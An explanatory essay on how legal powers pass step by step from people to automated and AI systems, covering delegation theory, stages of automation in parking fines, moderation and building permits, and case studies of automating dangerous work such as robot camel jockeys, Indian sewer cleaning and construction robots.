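# How legal and institutional powers pass to AI systems step by step, and why they are hard to take back

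## What it means to delegate authority to a machine

Delegation means giving a task or decision to a person or system that then acts on behalf of whoever held it before. Governments and companies depend on it. A finance minister, for example, cannot read every tax return, so officials read them in the minister's name. Computers have done part of this work for decades. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes large public agencies in which the officials who once dealt with individual citizens had vanished, and system analysts and software designers had become the key actors. A later chapter by Zouridis and colleagues gives tax departments, social security agencies and the bodies that collect traffic fines as examples of such agencies.

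Artificial intelligence (AI), meaning software for work that used to need human judgement, widens the range of what an office can delegate. Writers define delegation differently. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of people who use AI assistants, treats it as the transfer of authority to carry out a task. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, use a wider definition. For them, delegation includes splitting a job into pieces and passing one along, but it also assigns authority and responsibility, which raises the question of who answers for the outcome. The wider definition fits fines, permits and judgments better because somebody has to answer for them.

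### Tasks and legal powers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* entry, following the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, defines a power as the ability to alter one's own or another's rights and duties. Its example is a ship's captain who orders a midshipman to scrub the deck, which gives the midshipman a duty to clean a deck he had been free to leave dirty. Issuing a fine is also an exercise of power, because the person fined now owes money. Sentencing, selling and consenting change rights and duties too. Digging a trench, by contrast, is a task that changes the ground, and if a machine digs the trench in the wrong place, someone can fill it in.

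A legal power is different from the physical ability to produce an effect and from permission to produce it, and *Legal Power* (Lindahl and Reidhav, 2017) builds both distinctions into its definition. A parking warden still has the power to fine when the ticket printer is jammed, while a prankster with a perfect copy of the ticket has no such power. A warden who fines a neighbour out of spite breaks the rules, but the fine may well bind until someone sets it aside. Software that can print and post ten thousand notices a night has, by itself, only the practical ability, so the legal force has to come from elsewhere. According to Diver's *Legal Powers*, positive law (the law that legislatures and courts lay down) both creates and limits every legal power, and some people hold a power to confer powers on others.

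An invented case shows how a task can turn into a power. A city lets vans stand in a loading bay for 20 minutes, and a camera on a pole times them. Timing a van is a task. The city council then adopts a rule that a warden must issue a £60 fine whenever the camera records more than 20 minutes. The camera works as before, but its reading now settles whether a driver owes £60. The warden still writes the notice but has nothing left to decide. The same can happen without a rule if the warden cannot check the reading and acts on it anyway.

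Authority can pass to a machine even in trench work. If a foreman must send the crew home whenever an automatic survey shows that the trench's sides are unstable, the survey result determines whether the crew keeps working.

### Formal and real authority

On paper the warden still decides. Economists have terms for this gap, developed for human organisations. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. In one of its examples, shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

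Their model has a boss and a subordinate who must choose among projects that look alike until someone investigates. The boss learns what the projects are worth with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, and each can raise that probability only by putting in more effort. The boss can always overrule the subordinate. If she knows what the projects are worth, she picks her own favourite. If she doesn't, she accepts the subordinate's proposal, because a blind choice could be much worse. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. Suppose the boss masters one file in ten and the subordinate nine in ten. The subordinate's proposal then settles 81% of the files, even though the boss signs all of them.

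Signing unread can be a reasonable choice for the boss, because she gains less from checking a subordinate the better informed and more trustworthy he is. Suppose *B* is the value to her of the best project, α is the share of that value she can expect when the subordinate gets his way, and *e* is the chance that he is informed. Signing unread brings her α*eB* on average, so she gains (1 − α*e*)*B* by informing herself. With α and *e* both at 0.5, the gain is 75% of *B*. With both at 0.9, it falls to 19%. Aghion and Tirole add that a boss with many subordinates has less attention for each, and that she gives an urgent decision only a cursory look, or none if she trusts the subordinate enough. An office that buys software because it has too many cases and too little time already has both problems.

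Aghion and Tirole's model seems to apply only partly to machines. It is theoretical, and they concede that systematic evidence is hard to find because real authority is hard to measure. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) also points out that such theories largely predate modern AI. In the model, a main reason to delegate to a subordinate is that he has interests of his own and works harder when the boss leaves him alone. That reason transfers badly to machines, since a parking camera does not work harder when it is unsupervised. The part about information does seem to apply. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, extends it directly to AI, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even where managers keep final approval.

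Suppose the driver of one van in the loading bay has a disabled-parking permit that would excuse her, but she has left it on the dashboard, out of the camera's view. An officer who works only from the camera's pictures will never learn of the permit. Whoever chose the camera's position has largely decided her case without meaning to.

### Rules, predictions and proposals

How much of a decision a machine supplies also depends on the kind of software. In a rule-based program, people write out every condition. The program might issue a fine if the van stood for more than 20 minutes and its plate is not on the permit register. Anyone who can read the code can find out why a driver was fined. Tomašev and colleagues count the early expert systems, which encoded a specialist's skill, as a first attempt to delegate routine decisions to software. Human discretion in such a system moves to the people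 who write the rules, which is why Bovens and Zouridis looked for it among the software designers.

A machine learning program instead derives a statistical pattern from many past examples and returns a score or a prediction. In the parking office, it might read a number plate from a blurred photograph and report 97% confidence, but no line of code contains the reason for that reading. People still choose the examples and the score above which the office treats a reading as certain. If the office accepted 100,000 readings that all scored exactly 97%, and that figure was accurate, it would send 3,000 notices to the wrong vehicle's owner.

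A large language model is a machine-learning system that has learned from huge quantities of text and produces text in reply. According to Park, earlier tools made predictions that fed into somebody's decision, while a language model recommends an action and gives reasons for it. Given a driver's letter of complaint, the model can write a refusal that is ready to sign. Developers also build language models into AI agents, which carry out a series of steps themselves, such as looking up the record and sending the reply. *Babysitting AI Agents* notes that agents interpret vague, incomplete instructions and so have more discretion over how the work gets done. For example, an agent can act on the instruction "Deal fairly with complaints about the loading bay" even though it doesn't specify what counts as fair.

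A single parking office could easily use all of these together, with a learned model reading number plates, a rule-based program issuing fines from those readings, and a language model answering letters.

### Five stages and one parking fine

Engineers have long divided automation into levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this practice from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment, through the levels of driving automation, to AI agents. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and, at the highest level of autonomy, observer.

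They define the user as whoever asks for the agent's services, but a fine also involves a driver who did not ask for them. A scale for legal power therefore needs to account for the driver, and in particular for whether she can appeal to a human. The table shows the loading-bay fine at five stages of delegation.

| Stage | What happens | Who sees the evidence before the fine | Who can stop the fine | Whom the driver can challenge |
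|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The system informs | The camera alerts a warden, who walks to the bay | The warden, who sees both the record and the van | The warden, by writing nothing | The warden on the spot, then the city's appeals officer |
| 2. The system recommends or drafts | Software fills in a notice, and an officer at a desk signs or rejects it | The officer, who sees the photographs that the software selected | The officer, by not signing | The officer who signed, then the appeals officer |
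| 3. The system decides unless a human stops it | The notice joins a queue and goes out at six o'clock | The officer, if she opens the file in time | The officer, until six | The appeals officer, who may be the first person to look |
| 4. The system decides subject to human appeal | The notice goes out at once | Nobody | Nobody beforehand; the appeals officer can cancel it later | The appeals officer |
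| 5. The system decides finally | The notice goes out, and software also rules on any objection | Nobody | Nobody, for this fine | Nobody; she can only press the council to change the rules for later cases |

The largest change comes between stage 2, where the system drafts fines, and stage 3, where it decides them unless an officer stops it. If the officer does nothing, for example because of a day's illness, no fines go out at stage 2, but all of them do at stage 3. A permit on the dashboard also becomes harder to take into account at each stage. A warden at the bay would see it, but at stage 4 the driver has to know that it matters, photograph it and write a letter.

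Aghion and Tirole call arrangements like stages 3 and 4 "contingent delegation": the subordinate acts without prior approval, and the boss can step in afterwards at some loss to herself. In their model she does so only when she would lose more by leaving the decision alone than by reversing it, so smaller errors stay in place. If cancelling a notice takes half an hour of forms, a doubtful £60 fine will often stand, and the driver likewise weighs the fine against an evening spent contesting it. Tomašev and colleagues' practical rule is that tasks with irreversible effects need stricter control than tasks such as drafting an email.

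A system's stage is a poor guide to its capability. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. A few lines of rule-based code could issue fines at stage 4 while an advanced language model only drafts letters at stage 2. Data protection rules in Europe also limit how high a system may go, because they restrict decisions in which no human has a meaningful part.

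### How a system moves up a stage

Aghion and Tirole observe that a contract, a corporate charter, custom or the law can give human subordinates the right to make particular decisions. Authority can pass to machines in much the same ways, and also through the purchase of software.

A statute is the most visible way to delegate authority to a machine. The legislature uses its power to confer powers. Under such a law, the council's parking rules might treat the camera's record as sufficient proof and a notice as valid without a signature. The fine would then jump from stage 2 to stage 4 on a known date. People can read the law and look up the vote, and opponents know whom to lobby.

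A machine can gain authority through contract or consent, when the people its decisions will bind agree to them. For example, a supermarket puts up a sign stating that anyone who parks there accepts a charge calculated by its camera system. Consent is itself an exercise of legal power, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, because the person who gives it changes her own rights. How much a driver's consent counts if she has not read the sign is a separate question, but she at least had the chance to read it.

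When an organisation buys equipment, it can delegate authority without considering that as a separate decision. The parking office renews its licence, and the new version arrives with automatic issue switched on for every plate reading above 97%. The people who approved the renewal were thinking about the budget. Park calls the deeper version of this problem "stacked delegation", in which an organisation delegates judgement to a system whose limits an outside vendor has already set and the organisation cannot change. He tested the idea on 20 business scenarios with two options each, comparing Meta's Llama model before and after alignment, the training by which a vendor steers a model towards chosen values. The aligned version was substantially less able to change its recommendation, even when the circumstances gave it good reason to. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic were about as rigid or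 more so. In separate ranking tasks, alignment changed which groups' interests came first, so a buyer takes on the vendor's priorities together with the software. Park says the evidence on the commercial models is indirect because outsiders cannot test them before alignment. The two-option scenarios are also much simpler than most office decisions.

Habit can also shift authority to the machine. In her first month, the officer at stage 2 opens every file, enlarges the photographs and rejects a few drafts. The software is right nearly every time. By the second year she signs in batches and stops only when something catches her eye. The organisation chart still has her at stage 2, but in practice the fines go out unless she intervenes, which is stage 3. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) locates authority in how people interpret machine decisions, act on them and absorb them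 into the organisation's routines. Tomašev and colleagues borrow a term from organisation theory, the "zone of indifference", for the range of instructions that someone carries out without critical thought. They worry about AI agents that comply too readily, but the term also describes the officer.

Habit is the hardest route to see because the paperwork does not change, and every notice still carries a signature. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) calls human approval substantive only when the person can inspect the evidence, ask for further checks and override the recommendation. A signature does not prove that the person could do any of these. The number of rejections doesn't help much either. If the officer turns down one draft in 500, the software may be excellent, or she may have stopped looking, perhaps through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer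 without enough checking. Aghion and Tirole met the same difficulty with human subordinates. They suggest counting how often the boss overrules, but warn that subordinates hold back proposals they expect her to reject. They also distinguish a boss who chooses to leave small matters alone from one who signs because she doesn't know enough to decide otherwise, a difference that signed notices do not show.

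An auditor would learn more from the time spent on each file, since an officer who signs 600 notices in an hour spends an average of six seconds on each. But the auditor has to think to ask for it. Nobody voted for the change or ordered it, so there is no decision for the driver to contest or the council to repeal.

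## Why dangerous and demeaning work is often automated first

Authority can pass gradually to a machine only after someone has put the machine to work. Engineers and managers often start with jobs that hurt, disgust or bore people, which roboticists call "dull, dirty and dangerous". Cost is part of the reason, and hardly anyone objects when a machine takes over a job that was injuring somebody. There are large exceptions, since people still do some of the most dangerous and despised work in the world, and language models were first adopted in offices.

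### When a machine pays for itself

A firm that cares only about cost will buy a machine when

*yearly cost of the machine < wages saved + risk premium + expected liability*

The machine's yearly cost is its price spread over its working life, plus power and repairs. The risk premium is the extra pay workers demand for dangerous work. Expected liability is what injuries cost the employer in an average year, including compensation, insurance and lawsuits.

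Economists put a price on danger with the "value of a statistical life", which the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) describes as a person's willingness to pay for a small reduction in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation sets the value at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $13.2 million for 2023. Suppose a job kills 10 of every 100,000 workers each year. Multiplying that risk by $14.2 million gives $1,420 in extra pay per worker per year. For all 100,000 workers, the extra pay would total $142 million, or $14.2 million for each of the ten deaths.

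A robot costs far more than the $1,420 danger premium. Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025), in *Robots and Workers*, cite a 2013 estimate that a robot can cost as much as $50,000 to $100,000, including installation and programming. At the higher price, spread over ten years, with $5,000 a year for upkeep, the robot costs $15,000 a year. If it replaces one worker, the premium covers less than a tenth of that. The risk of death would have to exceed 100 in 100,000 for the premium alone to cover the robot's cost. Wages usually determine whether a firm automates, but danger can change the decision when the costs are close. A firm that pays a worker $50,000 a year would turn down a machine costing $51,000 a year, but adding the $1,420 premium to the wage would make the machine cheaper.

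Workers can demand extra pay for dangerous work only if they know the risk and can turn the job down. Liability depends on someone reporting the injury. Nakajima, Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous*, cite an estimate that official databases miss up to 70% of occupational injuries, partly because workers are afraid to tell their supervisors. Suppose one worker in 40 gets hurt each year and each reported injury costs the employer $40,000. Expected liability is $1,000 per worker a year if every injury is reported, but $300 if 70% go unreported. Employers therefore have a stronger financial reason to automate dangerous work where workers are well protected than where workers have little power to demand higher pay or report injuries.

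A labour shortage raises wages, and a firm that gets no applicants has to weigh the price of a machine against the orders it cannot fill. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, robots have spread especially fast in economies with too few workers and an ageing workforce. The number of robots per 10,000 industrial workers rose from 35 in 1993 to 255 in 2020 in the United States, and from 12 to 209 in the Netherlands. Dangerous and unpleasant jobs are often the hardest to fill, so firms tend to have two reasons to automate them, the shortage of workers and the danger itself.

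Cost aside, anyone who opposes automating dangerous work has to explain why a person should go on facing the harm. That is hard to do when a police robot can approach a suspected bomb, or a robot can work at height on a building site. The more serious objection is that workers whom robots spare from injury may earn less or lose their jobs. In the Dutch data that Acemoglu and colleagues studied, wages fell by about 5.4% for workers whose tasks robots could take over, and rose by about 3.4% for the rest. When the economists followed the same individuals over time, the effects shrank to a loss of 1% and a gain of 1.5%. The directly affected workers were also less likely to stay employed.

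### What counts as dull, dirty or dangerous

Nakajima and her colleagues at a robotics institute reviewed 919 peer-reviewed papers from 1980 to 2024 to find out what roboticists mean by their stock phrase "dull, dirty and dangerous". Only 25 of the papers (2.7%) define any of the three terms, and 80 (8.7%) name a specific job as an example. The most common examples are pilot, soldier and farmer, though few people would call a pilot's job degrading. Engineers seem to rely on a shared hunch about which jobs nobody wants. The review doesn't cover companies and governments, which may choose more carefully which jobs to automate.

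The team turned to the social sciences for better definitions. Dangerous work causes injury or risks harm, and dull work is repetitive and leaves the worker little autonomy. Dirty work carries a physical, social or moral taint. Physical taint comes from contact with things like rubbish or corpses, as in a janitor's or mortician's work. Social taint comes from servility, as in a chauffeur's job, or from involvement with stigmatised people, as in a prison officer's. Moral taint comes from doing work that others consider sinful, deceptive or intrusive, such as debt collection.

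The stigma attached to a job depends on the society as well as the task. Funeral directors and butchers both handle death, yet Americans rank funeral directors much higher. Nakajima and colleagues also describe "moral outsourcing", in which the public benefits from dirty work while the workers, who often work at night or out of sight, bear the stigma. People who never see a slaughterhouse are unlikely to campaign for better conditions inside it.

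Outsiders can also be wrong about what workers want. American refuse collectors suffer injuries at 3.6 times the national rate, and the public gives their job a prestige score of about 34 out of 100. Yet many collectors take pride in providing an essential service and enjoy the variety and the company of their crew. A US government safety institute recommends trucks with a mechanical arm that lifts the bins, which would prevent many back injuries. Such a truck needs only a driver, who works a joystick alone in the cab and may have a camera pointed at him. The evidence of pride comes largely from interviews and observation of particular groups, so we can't infer from it how many collectors would turn the truck down.

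### Robot jockeys in the Gulf

Camel racing in the Gulf states used to rely on small children as jockeys, because camels run faster with lighter riders. Traffickers paid poor families a paltry sum for their children or kidnapped them, and employers often starved the riders to keep them light, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. A child who fell off could die under the camels' feet. The Interior Ministry of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) estimated in 2005 that roughly 3,000 children were racing, about 2,800 of them under ten, according to Scoop's *UNICEF Seeks Safe Return Of Child Camel Racers To Home Countries*.

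Cost alone gave camel owners no reason to replace child riders with machines. Trafficked children earned almost nothing and could not demand extra pay for the danger. Owners also faced almost no liability. The UAE had banned riders under 15 in 1993, but *Dawn* found that nobody had ever faced justice for using them.

International pressure and the arrival of a substitute changed this. The Qatari inventor Rashid Ali Ibrahim had the idea of a small robot rider, and at the end of 2003 Qatar hired the Swiss firm K-Team to build one, according to the children's rights organisation Humanium. The first prototypes frightened the camels, so K-Team's engineers added a mannequin's face, sunglasses, a hat and a perfume that jockeys often wore. Qatar banned child jockeys in December 2004 and held its first robot race in 2005. Lighter, cheaper models soon replaced the Swiss one. The UAE introduced a new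 ban in 2005 and also ordered robots. Qatar had commissioned its robot a year before its ban, which suggests that governments found it easier to act once camel owners had a substitute for child jockeys.

The UAE agreed with UNICEF to look after the child camel jockeys until they went home and to support them for two years afterwards, according to The Daily Star's *UAE signs pact with Unicef to rehabilitate child camel jockeys* (2005). UN News' *UN Children's Fund helps repatriate underage camel jockeys to Bangladesh* reports that some of the first 36 to return to Bangladesh were only four years old. But official figures show that only 1,076 children had returned home by March 2006, about a third of the original estimate, according to Anti-Slavery International's *Child camel jockey programme extended* (2007). In *Backdated compensation ignores forgotten child camel jockeys*, the group later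 asked the UAE to explain what had happened to nearly 2,000 others. Part of the gap may come from a poor first estimate, which the ministry had planned to review.

The UAE also agreed to pay $1.43 million to 879 former jockeys who had gone home before the official programme began, an average of about $1,600 each. The robots did not completely end the use of child jockeys. Anti-Slavery International's *Ten year olds forced to risk lives racing camels in UAE* describes children still riding at one race after the ban.

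The robot jockey took over a task and gained no authority. Its whip moves when a person sends a radio signal.

### Sewer machines in India

In Indian cities, workers still climb into sewers and septic tanks to clear them, and the gas inside can kill them. At least 77% of the country's 38,000 sewer and septic tank workers are Dalits, the group at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, according to the German broadcaster DW. A 2013 law prohibits hazardous sewer cleaning by hand. In 2023 the government added a scheme called NAMASTE (National Action for Mechanised Sanitation Ecosystem). The government's Press Information Bureau describes mechanisation as the scheme's priority, with specially equipped emergency units for cities.

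Few workers have machines so far. Ease My Prep's *Empowering Lives* (2026), an exam guide's summary of a government release, reports that 983 workers received subsidies totalling 341.7 million rupees and bought 364 cleaning vehicles. The government had profiled 90,942 workers by then, so about 1% had received a vehicle subsidy, while 87,037 had received protective kit. In Delhi, officials had recognised 3,649 sewer and septic tank workers by February 2026 and set up 11 emergency units. The Patriot's *Manual scavengers in Delhi remain trapped despite safety schemes and mechanisation push* reports that even workers on the official lists were still waiting for promised help.

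People still die doing this work, though counts differ. Toppersnotes (2025), another exam guide, gives an official figure of 471 deaths from 2019 to October 2025. The Wire's *One sewer death every 45 hours* reports that campaigners count more than 1,726 since 2013. The dispute is partly about definitions. In 2023 the government told parliament that nobody had died from "manual scavenging", which it defined as lifting excreta from insanitary latrines. That definition excludes suffocation in sewers.

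The official figure works out to about 70 deaths a year, or roughly 75 per 100,000 workers the government has profiled. That is more than seven times the risk in the earlier example, though the true rate is uncertain because the lists probably miss many workers. At the American value of a statistical life, removing this risk would be worth more than $10,000 a year per worker, enough to buy a good deal of machinery. But that value measures what people are willing to pay for safety, which depends on what they can afford. Indian sewer workers are poor, and caste prejudice closes other jobs to them, so they cannot demand anything close to that much extra pay.

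Mechanisation has displaced few of the workers, since most are still in the sewers. The 983 who received subsidies became owners of the equipment, with an average of nearly three owners per vehicle. *Mapping In(dignity) Within the NAMASTE Policy Framework* (Karan, 2026) describes the policy change as a move from "rehabilitation" to an "enabling ecosystem". The scheme that NAMASTE absorbed was meant to help people leave manual scavenging for other work, whereas owners of subsidised cleaning vehicles stay in sanitation under safer conditions.

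### AI in place of content moderators

Content moderators decide which posts a social media company removes, and the job can mean watching violence and abuse for hours. Former contract workers in Kenya took legal action over their work for Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. They described post-traumatic stress and pay as low as $1.50 an hour, according to HuffPost Greece's *Meta*. Social Media Today's *Meta replaces moderation staff with AI, expands access to AI support bot* reports that when Meta announced in March 2026 that it would use AI more widely, it said the technology was better suited to tasks "like repetitive reviews of graphic content". The company also planned to rely less on outside contractors.

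Language models had already taken over about half of the moderation requests that people used to handle at Meta, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which relays the *Financial Times*. Meta aimed to raise that share above 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year. The newspaper expected Meta to save billions of dollars a year. Meta disputes that cost was the reason and points to quality.

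Low wages have kept people cleaning sewers in India, but they did not protect these moderation jobs from automation. A sewer vehicle can clean one sewer at a time, and each additional vehicle costs about as much as the first. Once a moderation model works, a company can run it on millions more posts for little more than the cost of computing, which can be less than the cost of paying people even $1.50 an hour to review them.

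Meta's move to AI moderation relieved people of disturbing work largely by ending their jobs. Most of the people laid off were outside contractors. The Decoder notes that Meta trained the models on human reviewers' decisions. Some of Meta's own moderation groups shrank by half or two-thirds, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). Moise (2026), in *Moderarea postărilor pe TikTok se schimbă radical*, reports that TikTok planned to cut about 300 jobs in Ireland, while offering some staff redeployment and adding hundreds of specialist posts in Dublin. More than 400 of TikTok's safety staff had left its London offices the year before.

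In content moderation, the machine takes over authority along with the unpleasant task. A model that deletes a post restricts what someone can say on the platform, and one that closes an account takes away access that its owner had under the company's terms. If the model deletes a post before the user can appeal, it is at stage 4, where it decides subject to human appeal. Meta says that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and catch 10% more violations, but those figures come from its own tests. Employees describe frequent errors in languages other than English and limited ways to appeal, while Meta says users can appeal. Former TikTok moderators said that software had mistaken fingers in the shape of a gun for a real gun. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026.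 The rise might partly reflect more people reporting their cases to the group.

### Whether robots make work safer

If robots take over dangerous tasks, injuries should fall where robots spread, and in American factories they do. *Industrial Robots, Workers’ Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) compared areas with more and less exposure to robots. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure was associated with about 1.2 fewer injuries per 100 workers a year. An earlier version of the paper estimated a fall of 16% overall and 28% in manufacturing, with no effect in sectors that had little exposure to robots. This is the pattern one would expect if robots caused the improvement.

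The same American areas had more deaths from drugs and alcohol and more mental health problems, perhaps because robots also threaten jobs. Gihleb and colleagues followed individual workers in Germany, where the same increase in exposure reduced the physical intensity of work by 4% and disability by 5% but had no clear effect on mental health.

Luo and three other economists found a similar effect on injuries in Chinese cities (*How robots have improved worker safety in China*, VoxDev, 2025). China's stock of industrial robots rose from about 127,000 in 2013 to 757,000 in 2019, while workplace accidents fell by 82% and deaths by 51%. The falls were larger in cities whose industries took on more robots. The economists roughly estimate that robots account for most of the improvement, which seems a lot for machines concentrated in a few industries. They found that job losses explained less than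 2% of the effect, and that most of it came from safer conditions within the same occupations.

George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) summarises a comparison of Amazon warehouses with and without robots by Greenwood and two other researchers. The robotic sites had 40% fewer severe injuries, such as broken bones that keep people off work, but 77% more minor ones, such as sprains and repetitive strain. Robots did the heavy lifting and the long walks, but in some cases managers then expected workers to pick items at two to three times the old rate.

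Other figures conflict with these. A union coalition counted 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's robotic sites in 2019, over 54% more than at its other sites, according to OnLabor's *Amazon’s approach to robotics is seriously injuring warehouse workers*. Amazon says that in 2022 its robotic sites had lower rates of recordable incidents and of injuries that caused workers to miss time. Both sides have an interest in the answer, and their figures cover different years. Greenwood's team classes strains that put workers on light duties as minor, and counting them as serious could easily reverse the result.

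All of these studies measure outcomes after employers installed robots, so they can't show that danger was the reason for buying them. The Chinese robots went mainly to car, electronics and electrical plants, with far fewer going to construction or furniture making. Robots are better suited to car plants, which repeat the same weld thousands of times in the same place, than to clearing drains, where every blockage is slightly different. Cheap labour also slows automation. More than three-quarters of waste and recycling workers in the Global South are estimated to work informally, usually without basic protections, and an employer who owes injured workers nothing can't reduce its liability costs by buying a machine.

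### What workers want to hand over, and what AI reached first

Surveys of office work offer evidence on the "dull" part of the phrase. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers about 844 computer tasks. For 46.1% of the tasks, the workers who do them leaned towards automation, even after thinking about job losses and how much they enjoyed the work. Their reasons included freeing up time for more valuable work, in 69% of the favourable answers, repetitiveness, in 47%, and stress, in 26%.

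Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026), in *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, asked 202 workers how pointless they found their own tasks. The questions drew on the anthropologist David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs" and included, for example, whether anything important would change if the worker stopped doing a task. When a task scored one standard deviation higher for pointlessness, workers' desire to give it to AI was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale. Workers also thought that such tasks needed less human involvement.

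The use and development of AI have not closely matched these wishes. Shao and colleagues compared their survey with records of how people used Anthropic's chatbot Claude around the start of 2025. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for 1.26% of use. The team also matched start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator to the tasks, and 41% of the matches were with tasks that workers did not much want to automate. The start-ups clustered around software development and business analysis. These figures are well over a year old, and use has grown since.

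Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, found a similar mismatch. They used the same 171 tasks as Ghia's team and a patent-based index of which tasks AI could perform or greatly speed up. Workers linked the more exposed tasks with creativity, happiness and freedom, and the less exposed ones with personal contact and emotional awareness. The index measures what AI might do, so it doesn't prove that employers are taking away the pleasant work. Still, workers can want to lose their dullest tasks while developers build tools for more interesting ones. Language models learned from text and code, so they could help with writing and programming long before robots could do manual jobs such as unblocking drains.

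A task that bores the worker can matter a great deal to someone else. In Ghia and colleagues' survey, processing loan applications and drafting legal documents scored high for pointlessness. Tasks averaged fewer than four ratings each, so the score for any one task means little. For pointless tasks in general, though, workers preferred AI that was fast, decisive and rule-following, and cared less whether it could explain itself. Ghia and colleagues warn that such tasks may serve compliance or accountability even when they feel empty. A loan officer may welcome a quick answer without reasons, but a rejected applicant will probably want to know why.

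## Construction: from site robots to permits and arbitration

Construction companies use robots to break up concrete. Other systems in the industry monitor workers through site cameras or check building plans, and since November 2025 companies in a dispute over a building contract have been able to let AI draft the decision that settles it. This range makes construction a good case for studying whether handing over physical work leads to handing over legal powers.

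### Deaths on building sites, and what the robots do

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1,075 deaths in construction in 2023, more than in any other industry. Falls, slips and trips caused 421 of them (39%). Transport incidents, which include vehicles striking workers on foot, came second. The death rate was about 9.6 per 100,000 full-time workers. This is close to the rate of 10 in the earlier example, where the danger premium covered less than a tenth of a robot's cost.

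Demolition machines are the oldest site robots. The Swedish firm Brokk has sold remote-controlled ones since the 1970s. An operator still controls every movement of the machine's arm, which carries a hammer or crusher, but does so from a safe distance, so a falling slab hits the machine instead of a person.

Hilti's Jaibot drills holes in ceilings for mounting pipes and cables. It takes the hole positions from a digital model of the building and locates itself with a surveying instrument. A worker moves it between spots and steps in when the ceiling doesn't match the model. The lift maker Schindler has a robot that climbs lift shafts, drilling holes and setting anchor bolts, which spares fitters some work where they could fall.

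Layout robots, such as Dusty Robotics' FieldPrinter and HP's SitePrint, print the floor plan on bare concrete at full size so builders can see where the walls go. Workers first have to sweep the floor and set up the equipment. Marking out a floor by hand is slow and hard on the knees but rarely fatal, so contractors presumably buy these robots for speed and accuracy.

Driverless earthmoving is easiest where few people are around. At the Naruse dam in northern Japan, the contractor Kajima has used automated dump trucks, bulldozers and rollers supervised by a small team in a control room. Bedrock Robotics, a start-up whose founders came from the self-driving car company Waymo, fits sensors and computers to ordinary excavators. On a crowded site, people still have to locate buried pipes, keep others out of the machine's path and decide what to do when the ground differs from the survey.

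Remote-controlled demolition is routine, but the newer machines seem to be used mostly on selected projects, and there is apparently no official count of them. Few of them reduce the risk of falls, the deadliest hazard in construction. A drilling robot can save a worker some trips up a ladder, but roofers and scaffolders still work at height.

### From a missing helmet to a written warning

Software that detects missing helmets finds each person in the camera's picture and estimates the probability that their head is bare. If the probability passes a threshold, the software sends an alert with a still image, the time and the place. A manager might also draw a zone around a crane on the screen, so that the software sends an alert when someone steps inside. An unclipped safety harness is harder to detect, because the hook may be only a few pixels wide or hidden behind the worker's body. Since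 2023, Hong Kong's government has required public works contracts above HK$30 million to use a "smart site safety system" that includes AI monitoring.

Even an accurate system can produce many false alerts. Suppose a system checks workers for helmets 10,000 times a day, and in 200 of those checks the worker isn't wearing one. If the system catches 95% of those cases, it raises 190 correct alerts. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,800 checks, it raises 98 false ones, so about a third of all its alerts are false.

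An alert can prevent an injury without any discipline, if a foreman walks over and hands the worker a helmet. In the United States, though, employers have a legal reason to discipline the worker as well. When the federal safety regulator, OSHA, cites an employer for a violation, the employer can plead "unpreventable employee misconduct". To succeed, it must show that it had a work rule, told workers about it, took steps to discover violations and enforced the rule when it found them. A log of camera alerts helps to prove that the employer looked for violations, and written warnings help to prove that it enforced the rule. The log can also hurt an employer who ignored it, because it suggests that managers knew about the danger. An employer is therefore legally safer with a warning on file for each alert.

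Suppose a scaffolder takes off his helmet for ten seconds to wipe his forehead. At stage 1, where the system only informs, the foreman receives the photo, knows the man and does nothing. At stage 2, the software fills in a warning and the foreman signs it. At stage 3, the site suspends a worker's entry badge after three alerts unless a manager cancels the suspension, so the scaffolder can lose a day's pay without anyone having looked at the photos. He would need the video from before and after the alert to contest the suspension, and his employer holds that video.

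### Who signs a building permit

After fires destroyed thousands of homes around Los Angeles in January 2025, Los Angeles County began offering permit applicants a plan-checking tool called eCheck, from the Australian firm Archistar. A designer uploads the drawings before making a formal application. The software reads them with computer vision, checks them against local rules, such as those on a house's height or distance from the boundary, and lists apparent violations. The designer corrects the drawings and submits them to the county, and staff do their own review. The building official, a human officeholder, has the authority to issue the permit.

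This is stage 1 because the software only provides information. It could become stage 2 without any change to the code if busy staff began skipping their own check when the report showed no problems.

California has gone much further with rooftop solar panels. A 2022 state law, SB 379, requires most cities and counties to offer an online system that checks whether a design complies with the code and issues the permit in real time. A federal energy laboratory developed one such system, SolarAPP+. The installer answers questions about the equipment and wiring, and rule-based software checks the answers. If everything passes, the system can issue the permit at once under the local authority's power, without an official reading the application. An inspector visits after the installation. The software can approve a design by itself, but its rejection isn't final, because a design that fails can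 still go to a human reviewer through the ordinary route.

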